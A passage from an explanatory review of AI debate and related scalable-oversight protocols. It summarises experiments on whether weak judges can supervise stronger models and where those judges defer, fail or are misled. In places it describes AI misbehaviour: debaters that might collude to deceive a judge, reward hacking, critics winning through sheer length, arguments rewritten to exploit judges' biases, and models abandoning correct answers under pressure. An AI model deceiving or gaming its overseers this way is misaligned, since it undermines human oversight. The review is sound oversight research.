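The first debater also claims that the story mentions no financial motive. No quotation can prove this, and the judge would have to read the whole story to check it. But a single quotation could refute it, so if an opponent who has read the story gets a chance to reply and doesn't produce one, the claim is probably true. The judge therefore still has to rely on the opponent's silence for claims about what a story leaves out. In this debate, that silence isn't evidence for the claim, because the first debater made the claim in the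 last round, when both sides wrote at the same time and the opponent couldn't answer it.

### From human debaters to trained ones

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The researchers picked questions that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation.

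After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, and either asked for another round or stopped. A debate that went on long enough would reveal the whole story, so each extra round cost the judge a little. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who called it fifty-fifty at the start scored −1. One who ended at 80 percent for the right answer after three extra rounds scored about −0.47.

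Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by giving each answer a 50 percent chance and ending the session immediately.

The debates revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 percent for the consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote a lot because nobody has tested their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it. If so, the judges were following something like the shared-premises rule without being told to, though the experiment didn't test this.

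A judge who took silence for agreement would sometimes have accepted false claims. Judges got 24 of the 154 debates wrong. In five of those, the debater with the right answer had failed to respond to the other side's argument, and in 11 they had left out important evidence, even though the debaters were experienced and had the story in front of them.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after a consultancy. About a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates was material it had already used.

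Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from models, partly by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive one. Their software labelled every quotation as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate, 54 percent after a consultancy and 48 percent with no help. For human judges, the corresponding figures were 88, 78 and 60 percent. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story.

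Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. When they judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the debaters could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. A GPT-4 Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own words helped the one defending the wrong answer. This comparison comes close to testing a judge who relies only on premises that both sides must accept, and the result favours such a judge, at least for questions about stories. The researchers allowed both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because they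 wanted the debates to read naturally. They also found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn it produced two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the debater's side. The judge didn't learn from these debates, and the training didn't use the correct answers, but the judge's accuracy still rose by 4 percentage points during training. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start.

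To find out why debate helps, they compared it with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge sees | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the judge's ratings averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants' arguments side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the evidence for both answers. Letting the debaters read and answer each other added only 2 points. Verdicts were equally accurate in single-round debates, where both sides wrote at the same time and neither could reply. False claims go unchallenged in such a debate just as true ones do, so the judge can't have gained by treating unchallenged claims as true. The quotations seem to account for most of the improvement.

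Debaters who are better at refutation might change that, since Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether their model refuted badly or the judge ignored its refutations. *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that debate needs the kind of investment companies already make in training models on human feedback. A later paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), describes training a strong model on verdicts from a weaker judge that stays fixed. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to reward.

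### Judges who lack skill instead of a text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that withholding a text creates an artificial gap between debaters and judge. A system more capable than people would probably also know more and be better at reasoning and mathematics. The team therefore ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images.

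Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so comparing debate with the judge working alone is a more demanding test. The table gives the results for the questions without images.

| Judge | With a hidden article | Without a hidden article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
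| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro most resemble the judges debate is meant for, because they were weaker than the debaters but not extremely weak. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate gave such judges little or no benefit when their disadvantage was in skill rather than access to a text. When there was an article, every judge did better by reading it than by judging a debate about it.

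This may be partly because companies train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so a model may be worse at judging for reasons unrelated to debate itself. The judge also has less to gain from a debate when it can already see the whole problem, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), because the debaters can add arguments but no hidden facts.

### Sources that can be wrong

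The text of a story determines what is true in it, and a judge who has never read it has no opinion about it. In 91 percent of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges started within 5 points of fifty-fifty. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who did have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, such as that men often develop more antibodies than women.

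Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite web pages that the judges couldn't open. The researchers deliberately included both accurate sources and misinformation, and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets so that there was enough to cite. A citation in these debates is a much weaker premise than a marked passage from a story, because a page may be false even if a debater quotes it exactly, and the judge has to guess which sources to believe.

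Debate still helped judges, who were right 63.2 percent of the time before a debate and 70.1 percent after it. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Mainstream judges and sceptics gained about equally from debate, with mainstream judges going from 64.2 to 71.1 percent and sceptics from 62.0 to 69.0 percent. Much of the difference between debate and consultancy came from mainstream judges who started out right. They switched to the wrong answer in 22.9 percent of consultancies and 8.6 percent of debates.

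The comparison with consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The gain of about 7 points within debates is better evidence because it compares judges with themselves. It is much smaller than the gains in the story experiments, where the judge knew nothing at the start and the quotations were certain to be genuine.

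In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate without a privileged text. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, a large gain that still left them not far above guessing. A consultant didn't help them. Among model judges that hadn't been given a false belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance.

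Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The model judges probably knew most of the facts from training, so they could learn little from the debates. This explanation fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, but it is still a guess because neither group varied how much the judge knew while keeping everything else the same.

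### Why a quotation can't close every gap

The story experiments give good evidence that debate can make up for facts the judge lacks. Human judges who read a debate in Khan and colleagues' study were right 88 percent of the time, while people who have read the story score an estimated 89 percent or more. The judge needs only a few sentences of the story and can understand them once a debater has found them.

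Checking quotes doesn't teach a judge the concepts in them. Suppose the boss who has to judge the perpetual motion box could use the same software. It could confirm that a physics textbook contains the sentence "energy cannot be created or destroyed", and neither the inventor nor the opponent could deny it. The boss would still not know what the sentence rules out, or whether a battery counts as an exception. The judges of the story debates didn't have this problem, because they could read English as well as the debaters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information.

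Quotations also can't make up for a lack of computing power. Given a list of 1,024 numbers, the software could confirm that a particular number is on it, but no quotation from the list shows what the numbers add up to. In a long computation, the debaters themselves may also be unable to find the step that matters. A model can read a story of 28,000 characters in seconds, so the debater with the right answer can always find the passage that supports it, if there is one. An obfuscated argument works because neither debater knows where the fault is, and debaters in the story experiments are never in that position.

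Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of verified evidence, such as experimental data for physics and simulators for mathematics. The meter on the perpetual motion box would be one example. Both debaters would have to accept its reading, just as they have to accept a marked passage. But the opponent would first have to work out which part of the box to measure, and the boss would have to see why the reading matters.

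## A 2026 protocol that resolves disagreements before the judge decides

In the story experiments, software could check whether a quotation was genuine, but the judge still had to decide the question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters try to settle the question themselves. Two models that have given different answers compare their reasoning and may change their minds, and a weaker model then judges the result. This closely resembles the shared-premises rule, because the judge mostly works from what two stronger models agree on. But the models agree on whole answers rather than premises, and in 98 percent of cases they left the judge no dispute to resolve.

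### How two models reach agreement

The protocol borrows from mediation, where a mediator helps two parties reach their own settlement, and from double crux, a technique in which two people look for the claim their disagreement turns on. It runs as follows:

1. Both models answer the same multiple-choice question separately and give four or five steps of reasoning.
2. Each model reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and states which side has the stronger argument on each.
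3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, writes out its reasoning again and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The discussion stops if the answers now match. Otherwise the models repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns in all.
5. The judge gives a final answer.

Each model resolves the conflicts on its own, and nobody checks whether the two lists match. The models get no reward, and their prompt calls them PhD-level experts and asks them to compare the two arguments, so they lose nothing by conceding. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater who concedes an objection is bound by that concession for the rest of the debate.

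In the formal description, the judge reads the whole transcript. But the judge's prompt gives only the question, each model's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns used and whether the models agree, leaving out the lists of conflicts. The prompt tells the judge to rely on the coherence of the reasoning rather than on knowledge of the subject. If the models agree, the judge can confirm or override their answer. If they still disagree after five turns, the judge picks the stronger case, or neither, and so rules on the whole question rather than on one disputed point.

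Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the models have to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, reasoning that 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, but the second equation leaves out a 7.

In the first turn, GPT-4o switched from 6 to 3/7, while Claude switched from 3/7 to 6 and called its own correct solution overly complex. In the second turn, they both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again, while Claude kept 3/7 and pointed out the missing 7. The judge accepted 3/7. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, both models would have agreed on 6, which was wrong, and the discussion would have ended. GPT-4o changed its answer in all three turns and rated its confidence as high each time.

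### Accuracy against debate and other baselines

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions from three sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering more than 100 subjects. They kept only questions on which the two debaters disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed 367 of them, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed 253. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered between 11 and 26 percent of the questions correctly on their own.

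In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for all five rounds, and the judge read everything. In double consultancy, each model argued for its answer over five rounds without seeing the other's case, and the judge read both cases.

| How the answer was reached | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
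| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better model (Claude or Kimi) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two first answers was right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50 percent. On average, the debates therefore didn't help judges choose between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did 12.9 percentage points better than debate, but always taking the first answer of Claude or Kimi would have done even better. To do that, a judge would first have to learn from other questions which model was more reliable.

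Jiang and colleagues compared resolution with debate in twelve settings, one for each combination of two model pairs, three question sets and two judges. Resolution scored higher in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in eight of those ten, which included all six comparisons with GLM and Kimi and two of the six with GPT-4o and Claude. The paper gives no intervals for the averages.

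They also repeated the comparison on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Resolution beat debate in eleven of twelve cases, averaging about 59 percent accuracy against 42 percent. Trusting either model alone would have given about 50 percent, so this is the best evidence that the discussions themselves moved the models toward the truth.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the result was the opposite for GPT-4o and Claude. Judges were right about 38 percent of the time after resolution and 57 percent after double consultancy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges may struggle to follow a long exchange on very hard questions. A simpler explanation is that the two models had usually agreed on the wrong answer.

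### Weak judges and agreed answers

To see how the judge's strength mattered, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge, but debate beat resolution by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. These figures have no confidence intervals and cover only the GPT-4o and Claude pair, because the judges hardly differed in ability on the other pair's questions.

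The ranking is also rather fragile. On GPQA, Gemma counted as the stronger judge because it answered 33 of the 126 questions correctly by itself, while GPT-4o-mini answered 31. Yet Gemma gained 15.9 points from resolution and GPT-4o-mini only 3.6, the opposite of the overall trend, in which weaker judges gained more.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the trend occurs because a weak judge can verify an agreed answer more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn from the disagreement. But weak judges might also do well because they accept whatever the models agree on, right or wrong.

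The results favour this second explanation. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues chart how often the agreed answer was wrong without giving figures, but the judge's accuracy allows a good estimate. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong verdict on 229 of 619 questions. Allowing for the two answers it overrode and the 12 discussions that ended in disagreement, between 35 and 38 percent of the agreed answers must have been wrong. If the judge had been verifying these answers, it would have rejected more than two of them.

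Changing the judge also made little difference to resolution. Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma as judges never differed by more than 4 points on the same questions and pair of models, compared with up to 22 points in debates. Jiang and colleagues expected this, and argue that when the models nearly always agree, accuracy depends on the models and hardly at all on the judge. This explains the trend without appealing to verification, since better judges improve the results of debates but cannot improve on an agreement they accept anyway.

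### What a concession was worth

A judge following the shared-premises rule would also accept the agreed answers. The rule assumes that a model would have objected to a false answer. Jiang and colleagues report enough about how often each model switched answers to test this assumption. The table gives the share of turns in which a model gave up the answer it held.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
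|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its concessions were no evidence of which answer was right. Only Kimi held on to right answers much more often than to wrong ones, and its pair did best. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

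The confidence ratings didn't help much either. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as a probability of 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25, then squared the difference from 1 for a right answer or from 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. They concluded that models were well calibrated when they moved to or kept a right answer (about 0.1) and badly calibrated otherwise (about 0.5). But a model that always reports high confidence scores 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 scored 0.068 when it switched to a right answer and 0.549 when it switched to a wrong one, so it must have reported high confidence at least 95 percent of the time in both cases.

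This matters for their proof that resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. The proof has a faulty step. It defines a score

β = the average of (Z − p)²,

where p is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and Z is 1 if the model picks that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model is then supposed to be wrong at most 4β of the time. But a model that is certain of the wrong answer has p = 0 and Z = 0, so β is 0 even though the model is always wrong.

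The step works if it instead uses a model's confidence in its own answer, as the experiments do, and that confidence is at least 0.5. The proof then guarantees that both models end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. On the scale used in the experiments, β is at least 0.0625, even for a model that is always right and always reports high confidence, so the guarantee is never better than 50 percent. A coin toss between the two first answers would also achieve that.

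### Cooperation without an opponent

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. That seems wrong for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, since its purpose is to let an honest debater win by exposing a dishonest one. In disagreement resolution, the honest model has no reason to expose the dishonest one, which only has to persuade it to switch answers. Against a partner like GPT-4o, that would usually take one turn. The judge would then accept the answer because both models agreed on it.

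The models could also cooperate to give a dishonest answer. Kovařík and Carey pointed out in 2019 that debaters whose rewards don't sum to zero have a reason to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that rivals in ordinary debate might also work together to deceive the judge. But a debater there can win by breaking the arrangement, while neither model in disagreement resolution gains by doing so.

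Open discussion among models often makes answers worse even when none of them is dishonest. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer questions, read each other's reasoning over two rounds and take a majority vote. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after the discussion than if they had voted at the start. Across their tests, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.90 between how often models abandoned right answers and how readily they agreed without independent reasoning.

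Instructions don't seem to be enough to prevent this. When Wynn and colleagues told models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, the models gave up right answers just as often. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o or Claude either to seek agreement or to resist it unless the evidence supported the other side, and the number of right verdicts on GPQA stayed between 84 and 86 out of 126.

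Having different models in the discussion may help. Carro and colleagues let panels of judges deliberate after a debate. In panels without diversity, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the minority with the right answer was more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Jiang and colleagues always paired models from different companies. Debate usually uses two copies of one model, which might do worse.

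*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence in favour of cooperation. It tested pairs of models on finding mistakes in other models' answers. When the debaters competed, they deliberately misread the task or made overconfident claims, and the judge did worse than a single model working alone. Debaters told to fill in what the other had missed did better than both the competing debaters and the single model. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the F1 score, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 61 with competition, 76 with cooperation and 75 for either model alone. Cooperation's advantage over competition thus came mostly from avoiding the damage competition did. The judge was also the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment doesn't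 show what a weaker judge would do with a cooperative transcript.

### Training the models

Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on their protocol, and their result would probably not hold if the models were trained to win. A model rewarded when the judge picks its first answer would learn never to adopt the other model's answer. The discussion would then become a debate, and these judges did no better than chance when judging debates.

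Rewarding both models when the judge approves their answer would fail in a different way. GPT-4o-mini approved nearly every agreed answer, so the models would be rewarded for wrong answers as well as right ones, and they could get the reward fastest by agreeing immediately. In a related setting, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) reports that rewarding consensus in preliminary experiments often made the models' conclusions less correct.

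In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the same model, as critic, argued against them before a weaker, fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, with the rest going to the critic. Without a critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the solver learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent when a computer checked the answers instead.

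The critic needed a word limit, however. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real flaws.

To teach two models to resolve disagreements, trainers could reward both for reaching the right answer, which would give neither a reason to mislead the other. But they could do this only on questions whose answers they already knew, and would have to hope that the models behaved the same way on other questions.

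## Do weak judges check the disputed point or defer to the debaters?

In disagreement resolution, the two models nearly always agreed, so the judge rarely had a dispute to settle. In an ordinary debate, one point stays in dispute, and a judge who takes everything else as given must decide which side is right about it. Several 2026 studies show how weak judges handle that task, though none used recursion or told judges to accept unchallenged claims. Each judge instead saw the whole exchange and ruled on a whole answer.

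### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested debates in which a proposer solved a problem and a critic read the solution and said whether it agreed. The two exchanged further speeches, and then a weaker model from the same company decided whether the solution was right. The critic was free to agree, and both sides could win. The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests could check, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out from a few examples how to transform a grid. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

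The judges' score is macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models: Qwen3.5 122B with a 35B judge on programming, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the puzzles. The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no significant difference for gpt-oss 120B with a 20B judge or for Qwen3.5 35B with Qwen3 4B, both on programming.

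The researchers say two conditions explain why some pairs gained and others didn't. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained, and neither did in the other two.

Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and noted whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing a program on some input. The table shows how often judges did such work in the verdicts that were correct.

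| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Proposer's defence, no critic | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 94% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 67% | 16% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 61% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

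No human checked these labels, so the steep drops in the last two rows are more reliable than the exact figures.

In one programming task, the Qwen3.5 35B judge found a fault by checking the point the critic raised. The program had to build a tree diagram whose branch sizes add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, which comes from placing one point above the other two (branches of sizes 3, 1 and 1). The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples printed in the problem and one trivial case, confirmed a property unrelated to the fault, and approved the program. When the critic raised the issue of the minimum total, the judge tried an impossible total, saw that the resulting diagram added up to 5 instead, and rejected the program.

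The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another task. The critic correctly pointed out that the program fails when the input is 0, where it should print 1. The critic said it prints 0 when it actually prints 4, but running that case would still have shown the failure. The judge instead wrote out a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program doesn't have, and approved the solution with 99 percent confidence.

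Speeches after the critic's opening added no measurable benefit. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. But the debaters kept arguing about the whole solution in these speeches, whereas a new round under the OpenAI rules narrows the dispute to a single claim, so the finding is only weak evidence about recursion.

### Checking or copying

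A judge can trace a program line by line and still reach the critic's conclusion. The study's counts of right and wrong verdicts let us compare the judge's error rate with the critic's.

| Debaters and judge | Judge sees only the solution | Critic's own opinion | Judge after the debate | Critic accepts a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
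| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 13% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge's error rate ended up within three points of the critic's, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. Replacing the Qwen3.5 35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge worked alone, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 after a debate. As in disagreement resolution, the judge's own ability hardly mattered once stronger models had given their opinion.

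The same team later added mathematics problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report gains in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The Qwen3.5 35B judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic had assessed the solution correctly and 0.47 when it had not. The critic tends to be wrong on hard problems, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, they concluded that the judge was probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although its prompt told it to verify the solution for itself.

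That sits awkwardly with the first table, where this judge did its own work in nearly all its correct verdicts. The two findings fit together if the judge's work mostly confirms what it has just read. It's also odd that the gpt-oss judge, which seldom checked anything once a critic had spoken, had a recall of 0.56 when its critic was wrong, higher than the diligent Qwen judge. (Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the pairs, because each critic fails on different problems.)

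A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because a critic makes the judge's verdicts more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate ahead of consultancy by about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 for the large Qwen pair on programming, and between 2.5 and 5 for the two pairs that gained on mathematics. The second objection, which they accepted, was that a critic who can agree makes the set-up "a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The gpt-oss judge's gain on mathematics also depends on the baseline. It did better with a debate than with a one-sided defence, but just as well when it saw only the solution.

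### What happens when proposer and critic agree

The last column of the error table gives the share of debates in which the critic accepted a wrong solution. An ideal judge following the shared-premises rule would have the same error rate, because it would accept every solution the two sides agree on and settle every dispute correctly. Such a judge would have cut the error rate from 12 to 7 percent for one Qwen pair and from 22 to 13 percent for the other, but it would have done no better than the real judge for Gemini, Opus and gpt-oss. The Gemini and Opus judges' remaining errors were almost all approvals of wrong solutions. The critic had probably accepted most of these too, and better handling of disputes would not remove those. About a fifth of the gpt-oss judge's errors were rejections of correct solutions. The ideal judge would avoid these, but it would also accept wrong solutions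 that the real judge caught.

Between 9 and 26 percent of the solutions that the critic endorsed were wrong, depending on the pair. Agreement on a small premise in a competitive debate should be more reliable, because the critic here was checking whole solutions to hard problems and was not rewarded for finding faults.

The reviewing model counted a verdict as a "shortcut" when the judge deferred to an agreement between proposer and critic. Under the shared-premises rule, the judge should defer to such agreements. Some of the gpt-oss judge's decline in checking is therefore consistent with the rule, though ignoring a correct counterexample is not.

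A judge following the rule and a judge weighing everything on its merits differ only when both debaters accept something the judge would have rejected. The rule helps if most of those rejections are mistaken and hurts if most are sound. In one transcript from the study, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct. The Qwen3.5 35B judge, whose prompt told it to verify independently, wrongly claimed that the program corrupted the end of a list. A line just above the one it cited prevents this. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

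The gpt-oss counts support the opposite conclusion. The critic accepted 170 wrong solutions out of 982, but the judge approved only 133 wrong solutions in all, so it must have rejected at least 37 that the critic had accepted. It rejected only 33 correct solutions in total. Even if the critic had accepted all 33, the judge was right more often than wrong when it rejected a solution both sides agreed on, so telling it to accept every agreed solution would have made it slightly less accurate. For the Qwen pairs, the published counts are not enough to tell whether that instruction would help.

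Making the judge more sceptical doesn't reliably help. When the researchers removed the instructions telling the Qwen3.5 35B judge to be suspicious and to build its own proof, its score without a critic rose from 0.66 to 0.75, while its score with a critic barely changed. The gpt-oss judge did worse without those instructions, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the researchers' software couldn't read.

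Some checks have no bearing on the verdict. Suppose the inventor of the perpetual motion box mentions that it weighs 20 kilograms, and the boss confirms this on a scale. The boss may trust the inventor more as a result, but the weight doesn't show where the electricity comes from. A judge with time for one check needs to know which claim the dispute depends on, and recursion is meant to identify that claim.

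### Beliefs the judge already holds

Under the rule, a judge should set aside its own opinion wherever the debaters agree and use its judgment on the disputed point. Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after reading debates about little-known technologies. They also tested whether debate could correct models that started with a false belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. Some model judges had a system prompt containing a general belief that was either true or false, such as the false belief that supersonic airliners never existed.

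Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief picked the right statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 4 percent to a still very low 20 percent. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found these instructions conflicting.

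The small open model Gemma 3 4B shows a different weakness. With no assigned belief, it chose correctly 72 percent of the time before the debate and 47.5 percent afterwards, which is about chance. The debate seems to have made it abandon what it already knew without giving it a way to choose between the two cases. A judge like this would probably gain nothing from setting its beliefs aside, because under the rule its verdict would depend entirely on a dispute it can't settle.

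Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with one general stance. A debater defending the false statement about supersonic flight had to keep maintaining that the airliners never existed, so the two sides had little common ground. Human judges improved anyway. Of the judges who ended up rating their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges. Both figures include people who later discussed their debate in a group.

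### Arguments that exploit the judge

The judge's ruling on a disputed point may also depend on how the debaters present it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who the culprit was in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and would earn a bonus if they named the culprit.

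In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. The rewritten side used jargon, included logical fallacies, was longer, or ordered information so that early impressions would influence how the rest was read. The story's evidence stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't isolate style because the rewrites also changed some of the arguments' content. The longer version added a reason, the version that exploited early impressions moved information, and a fallacy changes the reasoning itself.

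The rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the average covers only rewrites selected for their effect on model judges. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

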